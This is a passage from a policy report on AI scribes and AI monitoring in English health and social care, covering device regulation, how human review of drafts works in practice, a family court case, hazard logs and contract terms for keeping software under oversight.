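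The law firm Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS* does not resolve the contradiction either. It reports that the registry requires MHRA registration "where applicable", then advises suppliers that they will generally need it. The most sensible reading is that every supplier must complete a DTAC assessment, but only those whose products are devices must register them with the MHRA. The sentence about class I seems to be left over from earlier wording. A purchaser that needs certainty can ask the procurement hub that runs the registry for NHS England.

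In October 2026, NHS England's public registry listed 30 suppliers but did not show which of their products were medical devices. NHS England first published the registry in January, so some suppliers joined while class I registration was still compulsory. Their class I registration may therefore reflect the old entry requirement more than any medical purpose. A purchaser should ask each supplier whether it still regards its product as a device, and why.

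### The American test of independent review

In the United States, whether software is legally a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician can review the basis for its recommendations. Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition of a device in 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets the exclusion in its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a consultancy's transcript of the reissued text.

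Software escapes device regulation under this exclusion only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. The maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. The maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
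3. The maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. The maker intends it to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

A program that marks suspicious areas on a chest X-ray fails the first criterion because it analyses an image. It is still a device no matter how carefully a radiologist checks its marks. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their caregivers fails the third criterion because it is not for health care professionals.

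For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. They should also explain in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, and on what data. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out anything missing or unexpected. The FDA warns against overloading the user with information and says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether they have met the criterion. An English purchaser could use the same list to judge whether a product gives its reviewers the information they need.

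One of the FDA's examples shows how software can fail this test even when the clinician has enough time and training. The software reads a patient's record after a mammogram and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and the labelling describes its purpose and users. But the clinician cannot see clearly which information it took from the record, whether the developers validated it on separate data, or which variables drove the recommendation. The FDA therefore treats the software as a device.

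Software for time-critical decisions also fails the fourth criterion, so an alarm for sepsis or stroke is a device. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user cannot adequately consider other information. Covington, a law firm, notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has only moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth. It has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. A clinician with twelve minutes for each patient may have little more opportunity to examine an algorithm's reasoning than one in an emergency department.

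The 2026 revision did relax another limit, the one on software that gives a single specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Such software fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics can now qualify for this exception. This probably makes the clinician's review harder, because she has no alternatives on the screen to compare with the recommendation.

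The FDA issued the revision without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size, according to Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation.

Some products would probably have a different status in each country. Software that listed possible diagnoses from a patient's symptoms and laboratory results, with its sources and reasoning, could fall outside device law in the United States but would probably be a device in Britain because it suggests diagnoses. American makers get lighter treatment for such software only if they make a real review possible. The MHRA sets no similar condition for British summarisers. It does not require, for example, a link from each sentence to the recording. Both agencies look at how the maker designs and presents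 the product, and neither test measures whether clinicians review the output.

### Who checks that the review happens?

The MHRA excludes scribes that are not medical devices from its guidance and refers adopters in England to NHS England. NHS England tells organisations to ensure that users review and approve every output before anyone acts on it. In their joint letter, the two bodies ask boards to satisfy themselves that this happens, that staff know the product can be inaccurate, and that someone is clearly accountable for decisions based on its output. Neither body offers to check any of this itself. NHS England's registry covers suppliers' evidence but not how a particular trust's nurses use the product.

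The Care Quality Commission comes closest to an outside check. NHS England's list of what its inspectors may consider includes staff training and incident reporting, but not whether clinicians read the drafts they approve. The list is not exhaustive, so an inspector could still ask about this. But a provider could satisfy the listed items with a training register and an incident policy, even if half its staff approved notes without reading them.

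The NHS clinical safety standards apply whether or not the product is a medical device. In its hazard log (its record of what could go wrong and how it controls each risk), a supplier may well list clinician review as the control for a wrong or missing fact. The trust's clinical safety officer then has to judge whether that control works in the trust's clinics. This judgement is probably the most useful formal check available, but the officer works for the trust whose practice they are judging.

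The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which examines patient safety problems in England, announced an investigation into ambient voice technology in hospitals on 6 August 2026. According to Mills & Reeve, it will examine how the technology has contributed or may contribute to harm, and how people understand accountability for its safety locally and nationally. It expects to report in summer 2027. The investigation focuses on acute adult hospital care, so it does not cover the community nurses and social workers in the invented purchase. A single investigation also cannot replace regular checks.

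If a scribe used in England is not a medical device, no outside body is responsible for routinely checking that clinicians review its output, so the purchaser has to do it. Device status would only partly solve this, because the MHRA would not observe clinicians reading summaries. But the maker would have a legal duty to collect safety information from all its customers, and might notice that clinicians in several trusts were missing the same kind of error.

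### The dispute over the lighter rule

The MHRA says the guidance is meant to provide clarity. Its chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, said that NHS organisations, suppliers and clinicians had been asking which products are regulated as medical devices, according to HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies* (2026). With the guidance's worked examples, a supplier can now be fairly confident that a tool for summarising consultations is not a device, and that adding an insights button would make it one. However, the guidance is not legally binding, and purchasers still have to interpret marketing claims.

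The trade association techUK argues in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) that regulation should be proportionate to risk and that most scribes are administrative tools. It objects to a framework that would set the same requirements for a scribe and an algorithm that reads diagnostic images. The principle is reasonable, but device law already distinguishes between the two. A class IIa diagnostic product needs outside certification, which a class I scribe did not. The lighter rule frees suppliers from registration, post-market surveillance and the other duties of a class I manufacturer, which is a smaller reduction in requirements than techUK's comparison suggests.

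Suppliers can also bring products to market faster without those duties, and the NHS wants to adopt them quickly. NHS England is setting up national support for ambient voice technology, beginning with outpatient clinics, where it hopes less paperwork will give clinicians time for more appointments. If scribes do save that time, delaying their introduction also has a downside for patients. But the saving depends partly on how long staff spend on review, so a nurse who approves drafts without reading them will appear to save the most time.

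The RCP objects that the new approach makes risks harder to identify and respond to. It also warns that the regulator may treat similar technologies differently because of how their makers market them rather than how they work in practice. The MHRA's examples confirm this, since the plain summariser and the one advertised as guiding diagnosis do the same thing. Either could leave out an allergy just as easily. The MHRA could plausibly argue that the advertised claim still adds risk, because a clinician who has read it may trust the summary more.

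BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates also object that the ruling endangers patients and leaves doctors, who have no training in assessing such products, to decide whether the output is accurate. A doctor who was in the room can often tell that a note is wrong. But she sees only her own patients, so she is much less able to tell how often the product makes mistakes, whether it does worse with some accents, or whether a recent update changed anything. Someone has to compare results across many users to find that out, and device law no longer requires the maker to do so if the product isn't a device.

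techUK points out that trusts can still make device status a condition of purchase. It is hard to see how a supplier of a plain summariser could properly meet that condition, since the MHRA says that such a product is not a device. The supplier would have to claim a medical purpose, and a claim to support diagnosis could put the product in class IIa. A trust that mainly wants the maker to collect reports of errors and act on them could require that directly in the contract.

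## How is human oversight specified and practised in social care?

In social care, human oversight usually means that a social worker or carer checks the software's output before anyone relies on it. Social workers differ widely on how much checking this requires. In a care home at night, there may be no document to check, only an alert or the absence of one.

A clinician's note is usually accompanied by other evidence, such as blood results or the next doctor's examination, but a social worker's record of a home visit may be the only evidence there is. If that record leaves out that a man cannot get out of the bath alone, no later test will reveal the omission, and the council may decide that he does not qualify for help with washing. Social workers also rely on these records for safeguarding (protecting people from abuse and neglect), and a judge may read them before deciding whether a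 child can stay with her family.

Councils want AI scribes because their staff spend so much time writing. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that social workers spend at least 68% of their time on notes, forms, emails and other text. It also reports that more than 40 councils have piloted Magic Notes, an ambient scribe that sorts its summaries into a template for the council's case files.

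Many care tools fall outside medical device law, and their buyers may have fewer specialists than hospitals. In evidence to the Department for Education on children's social care, techUK asked the government to invest in councils' ability to commission technology. In a small care home, one manager may have to read the contract, train the staff and answer for data protection. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), many adult care providers do not yet use AI.

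### Who sets the expectations

The Care Quality Commission regulates care services whether or not they use technology. Its inspectors ask whether a service is safe, effective, caring, responsive and well led. The 2014 regulations it enforces do not mention AI, but they require care homes and home care agencies to keep an accurate and complete record for each person, use suitable equipment and employ enough competent staff. If software adds a false entry to a resident's care plan and nobody corrects it, the home is accountable for the inaccurate record, but an inspector who does not read that plan will not find the error.

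The Care Quality Commission assesses councils separately, on their duties under the Care Act 2014, the main law on adult social care in England. Some councils are about to merge or be replaced. According to *How CQC regulates during local government reorganisation* (2026), the commission will not usually carry out a full assessment in the year before a new council takes over, and is unlikely to do so in the six months afterwards. Staff could therefore use a newly bought AI scribe for a year and a half before a full assessment, though the commission can still carry out a narrower one if it learns of a risk.

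Social workers also answer personally to Social Work England, which registers them and sets their professional standards. The regulator commissioned a study of AI in the profession, which the organisation Research in Practice carried out in 2025. Social Work England's *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* summarises the views of social workers, employers, educators and AI experts, and considers what AI means for the standards. A council can use this research to plan training, but it does not add a rule on how to check a draft.

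Government departments issued two sets of guidance in the autumn of 2026. The Department of Health and Social Care issued the first in September, telling adult care providers that if they use AI in care planning, a member of care staff must review the plan for accuracy. The department also warned that there is little evidence that generative AI can create truly personalised plans. A manager has to decide how the review will work, starting with who does it. A carer who has met a resident twice can confirm his date of birth and allergies, but one who has washed and dressed him for two years can also tell whether the plan describes him.

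The second is the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), which both departments issued on 20 November. It is mainly for councils in England, though its principles extend to other care organisations. It is non-statutory, so it creates no legal duty of its own. The accompanying press release, the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), lists professional oversight among the guidance's main principles. In it, Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker at the Department for Education, says that organisations must take responsibility for governing AI and supporting its use. Buying an AI scribe and telling social workers to be careful would not meet that responsibility.

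The same press release promotes AI chiefly as a way to save time. In a pilot in Swindon, a tool for social workers cut the time needed to write up an assessment from 4 hours to 1.5, and the assessment conversation from 90 minutes to 30. The shorter conversation means an hour less with the person, which is hard to reconcile with the promise of more time for care unless social workers had been spending that hour taking notes. The release gives no figures for errors in the Swindon records or for the time staff spent correcting them.

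Ireland has one national guidance document on AI for both health and social care. The Health Information and Quality Authority (HIQA), the statutory body that sets standards for these services, consulted on its *Draft National Guidance for the Responsible and Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in January. *HIQA publishes first national guidance on AI in healthcare* (O'Shea, 2026) reports that the final version came out at the end of July, so a purchaser should no longer rely on the draft. HIQA intends the guidance to build good practice in all health and social care services, and treats accountability as its foundation. The guidance supports HIQA's existing national standards, and HIQA plans to add more about AI to those standards as it updates them. An Irish provider's legal duties still come from the EU AI Act, device law and data protection law.

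Some American care companies have written their own rules for using AI. In Senior Housing News' *'Every Vendor Now Sells AI'* (2026), the head of Distinctive Living says that staff must review AI-generated work and that anyone whose name is on a piece of work must take responsibility for the outcome. Priority Life Care lets AI inform decisions about care but not make them. These are executives' accounts of their own policies, and they don't show whether carers have time to follow them.

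### How social workers check drafts

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, ran the *Transcribing trust* project to find out how social workers use AI transcription in practice. Between spring and autumn 2025, its researchers interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, as well as senior staff involved in buying the tools. They published their report, *Scribe and prejudice?*, in February 2026. Summaries of the report count the interviewees differently. CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care, includes managers in the 39, while Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* counts senior staff separately.

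Social workers were enthusiastic, and many said the tools already saved them time. Councils' own evaluations concentrated on efficiency. Local Government Lawyer reports that the institute called the councils' approach to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch". A council that has measured only efficiency cannot tell its members how many assessments contain a false statement.

The social workers accepted full responsibility for what the tools wrote. But they had very different ideas of how reliable the tools were and what being the "human in the loop" required of them, according to the passage quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. CASCAIDr reports that some spent an hour checking a draft and others skimmed it in minutes. Both groups could truthfully tell their council that they had reviewed the draft. An hour is long enough to replay much of a visit, but in a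 few minutes a social worker can only look for sentences that seem wrong, and will probably miss an error that sounds plausible.

If a council lists "social worker reviews the output" as a safeguard, the check may therefore vary from one social worker to another. The council could reduce this variation by naming the statements that someone must always check against the recording. In the invented purchase, these might include anything about self-harm, abuse, money or who said what about a child. The social worker could read the rest more quickly.

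The institute also found that some staff went beyond note-taking and used AI uncritically to complete parts of care plans. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* highlights this finding. In the invented purchase, using AI to complete care plans would go beyond the permitted functions. The social worker's review would be a poor safeguard against this, because she would have asked for the output she is supposed to catch.

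The most alarming error in the study was a summary that recorded suicidal ideation that the person had not expressed. Social Work Today published the social worker's account. If she had missed the error, colleagues could have treated the person as a suicide risk, and in a family case someone might later have cited the entry as evidence about a parent. The entry would have looked ordinary to a colleague, because social workers do record such thoughts when people express them. Only someone who had been in the room or replayed the recording could have known it was false.

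The social worker noticed it. In an article with the same title as the report, *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), Imogen Parker of the institute gives false reports of suicidal ideation as an example of errors that staff caught, and says it is unclear how well human review works. Interviews cannot settle that, because a social worker can describe only the errors she noticed. If she remembers correcting one serious error in six months, the drafts may have contained one such error or ten. To find out, the researchers would have needed to compare a sample of approved records with the recordings. The 39 interviews show that serious errors occur and that checking varies, but they cannot give an error rate for any product or council.

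The institute recommends that the government fund research into the tools' effects through a dedicated centre, and that councils define the outcomes they intend before they buy. A council that followed the second recommendation could include the accuracy of its records among those outcomes, and would then have to measure that accuracy.

### A report that a court could not rely on

Care records can be used in court, where lawyers have a strong reason to examine them closely. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning that social workers' use of these tools is already affecting the integrity of written documents and poses significant risks for family justice. A Family Court judgment shows what can happen when nobody properly reads the software's output.

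In *Cornwall Council v M and F*, decided in 2026, the council asked for care orders for three children. An independent social worker wrote several expert reports for the case. She did not disclose in the first report that she had used Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose AI assistant. She later said she had used it to organise and help draft the report, and had reviewed, amended and verified all the content. Two of her later reports still contained Copilot's comments on its own wording, including one that described a version as shorter and more likely to withstand cross-examination. In the witness box, she said that Copilot had generated the whole of one report from her notes, but maintained that the opinions in it were hers.

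The court gave her evidence no significant weight, partly because of the AI use and partly because the evidence lacked rigour and clear thinking. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026) describes the stray comments as a sign of inadequate human oversight. Anyone who reads all of a report before signing it should notice a remark about cross-examination, but a false, well-written sentence about a parent is much harder to notice.

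The court treated transcription as a low-risk use and was much more concerned about software that writes an entire report from notes. An ambient scribe does some of both, because it transcribes and also writes several pages of summary under the council's headings. The judgment concerned an outside expert and a different kind of product, so it does not decide how a court would treat a council's own assessment. But the law firm expects courts to apply the approach more widely, and a council's lawyers would want evidence of what the social worker contributed. Keeping the first draft with the approved version would help. Keeping the recording too would help more, though data protection law discourages councils from holding such sensitive material for longer than they need it.

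### How carers judge an unchecked record

Meers and colleagues tested whether people regard an assessment as fair when nobody checks the AI's notes. They recruited 1,127 carers in England through Prolific, an online survey panel, and analysed the answers of the 1,102 who passed an attention check. Half of these cared for someone whose social care needs had been assessed, and a tenth had been assessed themselves.

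All participants read about Alex, who has a chronic health condition and trouble moving around. A social worker visits Alex at home for about an hour, and Alex becomes tearful. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three endings. In one, the social worker types notes during the conversation. In another, software records the visit and writes a summary, which the social worker checks and corrects. In the third, she downloads the software's summary without checking it against the recording. In all three, she then decides what Alex needs.

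Participants rated the process on nine statements about fairness. The table gives the percentage who agreed with each statement minus the percentage who disagreed, so a negative score means more people disagreed than agreed.

| The process... | Typed notes | AI notes, checked | AI notes, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| let Alex express themselves | 72.7 | 64.5 | 52.0 |
| gave enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
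| respected privacy and confidentiality | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |
| treated Alex as a person | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
| aimed to understand Alex's situation fully | 56.8 | 44.7 | −4.1 |
| gave Alex enough control | 18.1 | 5.6 | −43.7 |
| collected only the minimum information | 18.4 | 8.5 | 15.0 |
| was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |
| was impartial | 48.8 | 45.0 | 10.7 |

Unchecked AI notes scored significantly lower than both alternatives on every statement except the one about collecting only the minimum information, or eight of the nine. The story's ending had its largest effect on whether people thought the process treated Alex as a person. It explained about 11% of the variation in those ratings, a substantial effect for a change of a few sentences.

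In the statistical results, when the social worker checked the AI's notes, people rated the process much as they rated typed notes on six statements (the article's text says five but lists six). They still rated typed notes higher on privacy, treating Alex as a person and collecting only the minimum information. A council is therefore unlikely to resolve objections to the recording itself by promising careful review.

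The experiment measured how people judge a check that they have been told about. Alex would not normally know whether the social worker had read the summary. If a council tells residents that a professional checks every record, they may well trust the process more, whether or not the professional does so. The version with checking described a conscientious social worker who corrected the summary where necessary, so participants did not rate the two-minute skim that some social workers described to the Ada Lovelace researchers. Participants were also reacting to a story, and the researchers who ran the experiment do not claim that their sample represents the public.

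In written comments, some of the participants the researchers call "cautious adopters" wanted the person assessed to receive the summary and be able to correct it. This could add a safeguard, because that person knows things no manager or auditor does and would notice at once if the summary wrongly said they had suicidal thoughts. A council could offer this routinely, but it could not treat the lack of a reply as confirmation that the summary is accurate. Someone with dementia may be unable to check it, and someone who has disclosed abuse may be in danger if it arrives at the home they share with the abuser.

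### Monitoring when no clinician is present

Many care homes have no nurse on duty at night, so care assistants have to oversee any monitoring equipment. An acoustic system monitors sound in residents' rooms and alerts staff to disturbances, such as a possible fall. Other sensors track movement, breathing or heart rate. The Department of Health and Social Care describes such systems as able to "think independently", much as a human does. That description could mislead buyers, who need to know which events the equipment can detect and how often it misses them.

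Suppose a home with thirty residents has two care assistants on at night. When an alert sounds, one of them has to decide whether to go to the room or, if the system allows it, listen in. If she finds a resident on the floor, she has to judge whether it is safe to move him and whether to call an ambulance. Overseeing the system also means knowing what to do if an alert sounds while both assistants are lifting another resident. A faster sensor will not help if nobody is free to respond, so the home's instructions have to say who answers next. They also have to say who may switch off a faulty sensor.

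A care assistant can disregard a false alert after checking on the resident, but if the system misses an incident, nothing prompts her to look. The department lists fewer intrusive night-time checks as a benefit of acoustic monitoring, and residents who sleep through the night do gain from it. But staff also relied on those checks to find residents who had slipped quietly to the floor. A home that stops the checks altogether loses its main way of discovering what its system misses. It could keep a few for the residents most likely to fall, or for those who could not call out.

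The department's guidance links to an account of Hartland House, a care home. According to the account's title, an AI lamp cut falls by 84%. This result from one home is encouraging, but it does not show how many of the remaining falls the lamp detected or how quickly someone came.

The carer has a larger role in pain assessment. The software analyses a resident's face for muscle movements that indicate pain, which can help when the resident cannot describe it. The carer then follows a guided list to record other signs, such as how the resident moves and the sounds they make, and the software calculates a score. The carer is supposed to question that score, but she is not an independent check on it because she supplied some of the information. If she misreads a groan, for example, the score will include her error.

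A carer may know things about a resident that pain-scoring software does not take into account. A resident with Parkinson's disease may show little expression even in severe pain, but his regular carer may recognise that he is in pain when he refuses breakfast. Overriding the system then means ringing a nurse or GP despite a low score. The home has to explicitly allow her to do this, and whoever answers the phone has to take her judgement as seriously as the score.

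In people's own homes, the person overseeing the AI may be a relative rather than an employee. The London Borough of Sutton uses sensors on fridges, kettles and doors to detect changes in a person's routine, such as a missed meal. The system alerts close relatives or carers, who can then call round, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI sensors on fridges and kettles helping vulnerable people to live independently*. A council can train and roster its own staff, but it cannot require a relative to leave work to respond to an alert. Before it counts a relative as part of the oversight, it has to ask whether they agree, and arrange for someone else to go when they cannot.

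## What can supplier documents and contract terms prove?

A supplier's documents can show how it expects people to oversee its product, and sometimes how well the software did in tests. They cannot show whether a particular trust's nurses or a care home's night staff catch the software's errors, because the supplier wrote the documents before those staff had used it. A contract cannot show this either, but it can give the purchaser the right to obtain the records it needs to find out, and to act on them.

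### What each document shows

A device certificate is the weakest evidence of oversight among supplier documents, though it looks the most official. Joshi and Cushnan describe the CE mark, the European mark of conformity, as a "minimum threshold" for safety and performance. The purchaser should check that the certificate covers the version offered and the intended use. Some makers of class I scribes seem to have prepared their own declarations of conformity in a hurry. York (2026) reports in *MHRA Ambient Voice Technology Guidance 2026* that suppliers rushed to set up quality systems, write technical files and register with the MHRA after NHS England issued its first guidance on scribes in April 2025, and that NHS leaders and commentators questioned the quality of the results. York's firm sells compliance services, so it has an interest in the subject.

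The instructions for use are more helpful, because they set out what the maker leaves to the user. A purchaser can mark every sentence that gives staff something to check. Suppose the invented scribe's manual tells nurses to compare medicine names with the recording. The trust then needs to know how long the product keeps the recording, a question NHS England suggests asking. If the product deletes the audio as soon as the draft appears, nurses cannot follow the instruction. A scribe that is not a medical device may come with only a usage policy, which should describe the safeguards that stop users from prompting it for diagnoses.

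The DTAC form mostly confirms that other documents exist, and someone still has to read them. In general practice, others may already have done so. Essex LMC's *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026), advice from a committee that represents local GPs, describes IM1 pairing, a process NHS England manages for products that connect to GP record systems. For an AI product, it includes a review of the safety case, the hazard log, the data protection impact assessment and any device registration. This seems much more thorough than checking that the files exist. But the reviewers assess the product, not the practice that will use it, and the trust and the council cannot rely on pairing if their scribe does not connect to a GP system.

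The figures in a validation study take some care to read. Joshi and Cushnan explain that sensitivity is the share of real cases the software finds, while specificity is the share of negative cases it correctly identifies as negative. Many products calculate a probability and raise an alert when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes a fall detector miss fewer falls but raise more false alarms. The "area under the curve", a popular summary figure, does not take the threshold into account, so a care home that wants to know how many alerts its two night staff will face should ask for results at the threshold it will use.

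If the supplier tested only the software, its study can't show how many faulty drafts will enter the record, because that also depends on how many the reviewer misses. Suppose that staff use an AI scribe to produce 2,000 drafts a week and 5% contain a serious error. If nurses catch 90% of the 100 faulty drafts, 10 reach the record, but if they catch only half, 50 do. A trust that expected the 90% catch rate would then have five times as many faulty drafts in its records as it planned for, even if the supplier's 5% figure was correct.

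Training material shows what the supplier or the trust told staff. It is more convincing if it includes real mistakes the product has made, such as an omitted allergy, than if it only tells people to stay alert. NHS England's guidance links to a case study of City Health Care Partnership, where a team used a trial of a scribe to develop training specific to that product. A purchaser can ask its supplier for examples of errors from earlier customers, though a supplier that says it has none has probably not looked for them.

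### Questioning "clinician review" in a hazard log

The safety case needs the closest reading. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a study protocol, traces safety cases to the nuclear industry and explains how they differ from a compliance check. In a compliance check, people assume a technology is safe if its maker has followed certain technical standards. In a safety case, the maker usually has to argue, with evidence such as hazard analyses, tests and trials, that it has understood all the relevant risks and dealt with them sufficiently. A purchaser can therefore disagree with a safety case even if the paperwork is complete.

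The hazard log contains the details of that argument. For the invented scribe, one entry might describe a summary that omits a patient's penicillin allergy, which could lead a doctor to prescribe it. The supplier rates the harm as major and the likelihood as medium, then lists "clinician review" as the control and lowers the likelihood to very low. The whole reduction in risk depends on that review, so the trust's clinical safety officer should ask the supplier what it means by the term.

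The officer can start by checking who reviews the draft and what information they see. The nurse who made the visit may remember the patient mentioning penicillin, but a colleague who approves her drafts while she is on leave did not hear the conversation. A reviewer who sees only the summary can't tell from it that something was left out, but one who also has the transcript or the patient's existing allergy list can check the summary against them. NHS England suggests asking whether users can still review the transcript after the product has generated its other outputs.

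The time staff will have to check drafts is harder to establish from a document. A supplier may assume that a nurse reads each draft immediately after the visit, but a district nurse with eleven visits may read them all in her car at five o'clock. The trust can work out from its own rosters how much time nurses have, and ask whether the supplier's reviewers had a similar amount in any test.

The officer also needs to ask how often reviewers caught the errors. If the supplier has measured this, the log should give the number of errors, the number caught and who the reviewers were. If nobody has measured it, the new likelihood rating is a guess. The trust may still go ahead, but it should record the rating as a guess and plan to test it.

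Some errors are almost impossible to catch by reading a system's output. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) mentions a mistake in how QRISK2, a heart disease risk calculator, mapped clinical codes. Clinicians later had to review seven years' worth of incorrectly scored patients. A wrong risk score looks just like a right one, so "clinician review" would have been a poor control for that hazard unless the clinician recalculated the score by another method.

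The trust could also count how many hazards in the log depend on human review. If review is the only control for omitted allergies, invented symptoms, wrong doses and notes filed under the wrong patient, those hazards are not independent, because one exhausted nurse could miss all of them on the same evening. The trust could ask the supplier to add a software control for the worst hazards, such as blocking approval until someone has confirmed the allergies field.

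A problem arises when the supplier's and purchaser's logs refer to each other. Oskrochi and colleagues explain that a supplier can reuse one DCB0129 safety case for all its customers. The safety case lists clinician review as a control because each trust will provide the clinicians. If the trust then copies that entry into its own DCB0160 log because the supplier's safety officer has already accepted it, both documents rely on a control that neither organisation has examined.

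Trusts do not yet have national examples of hazard logs and safety cases to work from. NHS England plans to publish some during 2026 and 2027, according to its *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*. A worked entry for clinician review, with all four answers filled in, would probably help small purchasers more than another list of principles.

### The national registry of scribe suppliers

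NHS England's registry collects much of this paperwork. It had 19 suppliers when it opened in January 2026, according to HTN's *NHS England lists 19 suppliers meeting criteria for ambient voice registry* (2026), and 30 by October. The notice for suppliers requires each one to provide its DTAC assessment, evidence of benefit in the NHS, a document on performance and monitoring, indicative prices and a video of the product doing what the supplier claims. NHS England's procurement hub checks that each submission is complete, but suppliers must keep their documents up to date themselves.

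Using the registry can save a purchaser the time of requesting the same files from every bidder. NHS organisations can see the files by contacting the hub. The registry page does not mention councils, so in the invented purchase the trust should ask for the files and find out whether it may share them.

But a supplier chooses what to submit. It can offer a case study as evidence of benefit, but is unlikely to pick a clinic where staff stopped using the product. A video can show that the scribe drafts a good letter, but not that it never suggests a diagnosis, because the supplier would leave out any moment when it did. The notice lists clinical review for approval among the capabilities that products "may include", so a purchaser that wants staff to approve every output should require this itself rather than assume that every listed product enforces it.

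NHS England does not endorse any supplier on the registry. But Bird & Bird describe the registry as "an accepted list of suppliers", which a manager could easily take to mean that the suppliers are approved.

The purchaser also has to form its own view on whether a listed product is a medical device. Version 2 of NHS England's guidance advises doing this without relying on the supplier's declaration. Version 3 is weaker because it only calls for the product to have been "correctly considered" under device regulation, and a supplier could argue that its own assessment satisfies this.

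Buyers have more reason to follow the old advice now than when NHS England gave it. While the registry required class I registration, a listed supplier at least had to sign a declaration of conformity. York points out that buyers should no longer expect a declaration from every supplier, and recommends that they check whether the software's functions make it a device and how the supplier reached its conclusion. The trust and the council could ask for that reasoning in writing, then compare it with the supplier's website and the MHRA's worked examples.

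### Contract terms that make oversight enforceable

Supplier documents describe a product as it was when the supplier wrote them, but the purchaser may use it for years afterwards. The contractual rights that NHS England and the MHRA expect boards to secure therefore have to last for the whole contract term, but neither body supplies the wording. The table gives terms that the trust and the council could use for the invented scribe. The periods are only illustrative.

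| Term | What the contract could require |
|---|---|
| Permitted functions | The scribe may transcribe, summarise and draft letters. The supplier must disable everything else and get written consent before it enables anything new. |
| Updates | The supplier gives 30 days' notice of changes to the model, its built-in instructions or its settings, and provides a test version. The update goes live only after the purchaser has retested it. |
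| Logs | The purchaser can export each first draft, the approved version, the approver's name and the times of opening and approval. |
| Stop control | Named staff can switch the scribe off for one team or for everyone, at any hour, without calling the supplier. |
| Incidents | The supplier reports serious errors within two working days, including those found by other customers, and investigates the purchaser's own reports. |
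| Exit | The purchaser can leave without penalty if the scribe fails a retest, and receives its records in a usable format. |

The rest depends on the list of permitted functions, because without it the supplier can describe an unwanted feature as an improvement. The list also has to cover what the purchaser does. NHS England warns that customising a scribe, for instance by developing templates for its outputs, may affect who is liable. If a social work manager adds the heading "Eligible needs" to a template and the scribe fills it in, the supplier could reasonably say that the council created the function.

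No supplier of a product built on a large language model can honestly promise that it will never produce an out-of-scope output, so a clause that demands this may leave the purchaser with a promise both sides know to be false. The two sides would do better to agree on a test, the highest failure rate the purchaser will accept, and how quickly the supplier must fix any failure. Joshi and Cushnan similarly suggest that the purchaser decide how much decline in performance over time it can tolerate, and ask how the supplier will respond if the model declines further than that.

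Suppliers may resist the term on updates, because a firm that runs one version of its software for all its customers cannot easily keep an old one going for a single trust. The trust could instead accept the update with the new features switched off, or stop using the scribe until it has tested the update. Both options depend on advance notice, so the purchaser should insist on notice even if it gives up the right to delay updates. The clause should also cover changes to settings.

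Purchasers need access to logs because approval times and edits are their main evidence of what reviewers did. NHS England suggests asking how long the product keeps audio, transcripts, final outputs and records of users' actions. If the supplier deletes first drafts after a week, the trust cannot later compare them with what its nurses approved. Joshi and Cushnan note that sending data back to the supplier to improve its model may count as a clinical investigation and require separate approval.

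The supplier needs to demonstrate the stop control before anyone signs the contract. The contract may say that the trust can suspend the AI scribe, but if only the supplier's helpdesk can do it and the helpdesk closes at 6pm, a nurse working later that evening can't stop it. The trust itself also has to provide another way for her to write her notes when the scribe is off.

Ordinary service levels do not cover functions, logs or errors. NHS England gives 99.9% availability as an example uptime target and recommends agreeing response times for technical problems. A supplier could meet both while its AI scribe omitted an allergy from every tenth summary. The contract should therefore set consequences, such as a refund, suspension or termination, for breaching the terms on functions, logs and errors as well as for downtime.

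Liability terms such as a good indemnity might repay the trust for a claim after something has gone wrong, but they do not help a nurse notice the error. NHS England describes the law on claims involving AI as "complex and largely uncharted". Joshi and Cushnan also recommend planning from the start for decommissioning, when the purchaser stops using the product. A purchaser that cannot retrieve its records will find it very hard to leave the contract, even if it has the right to.

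### How much checking purchasers do

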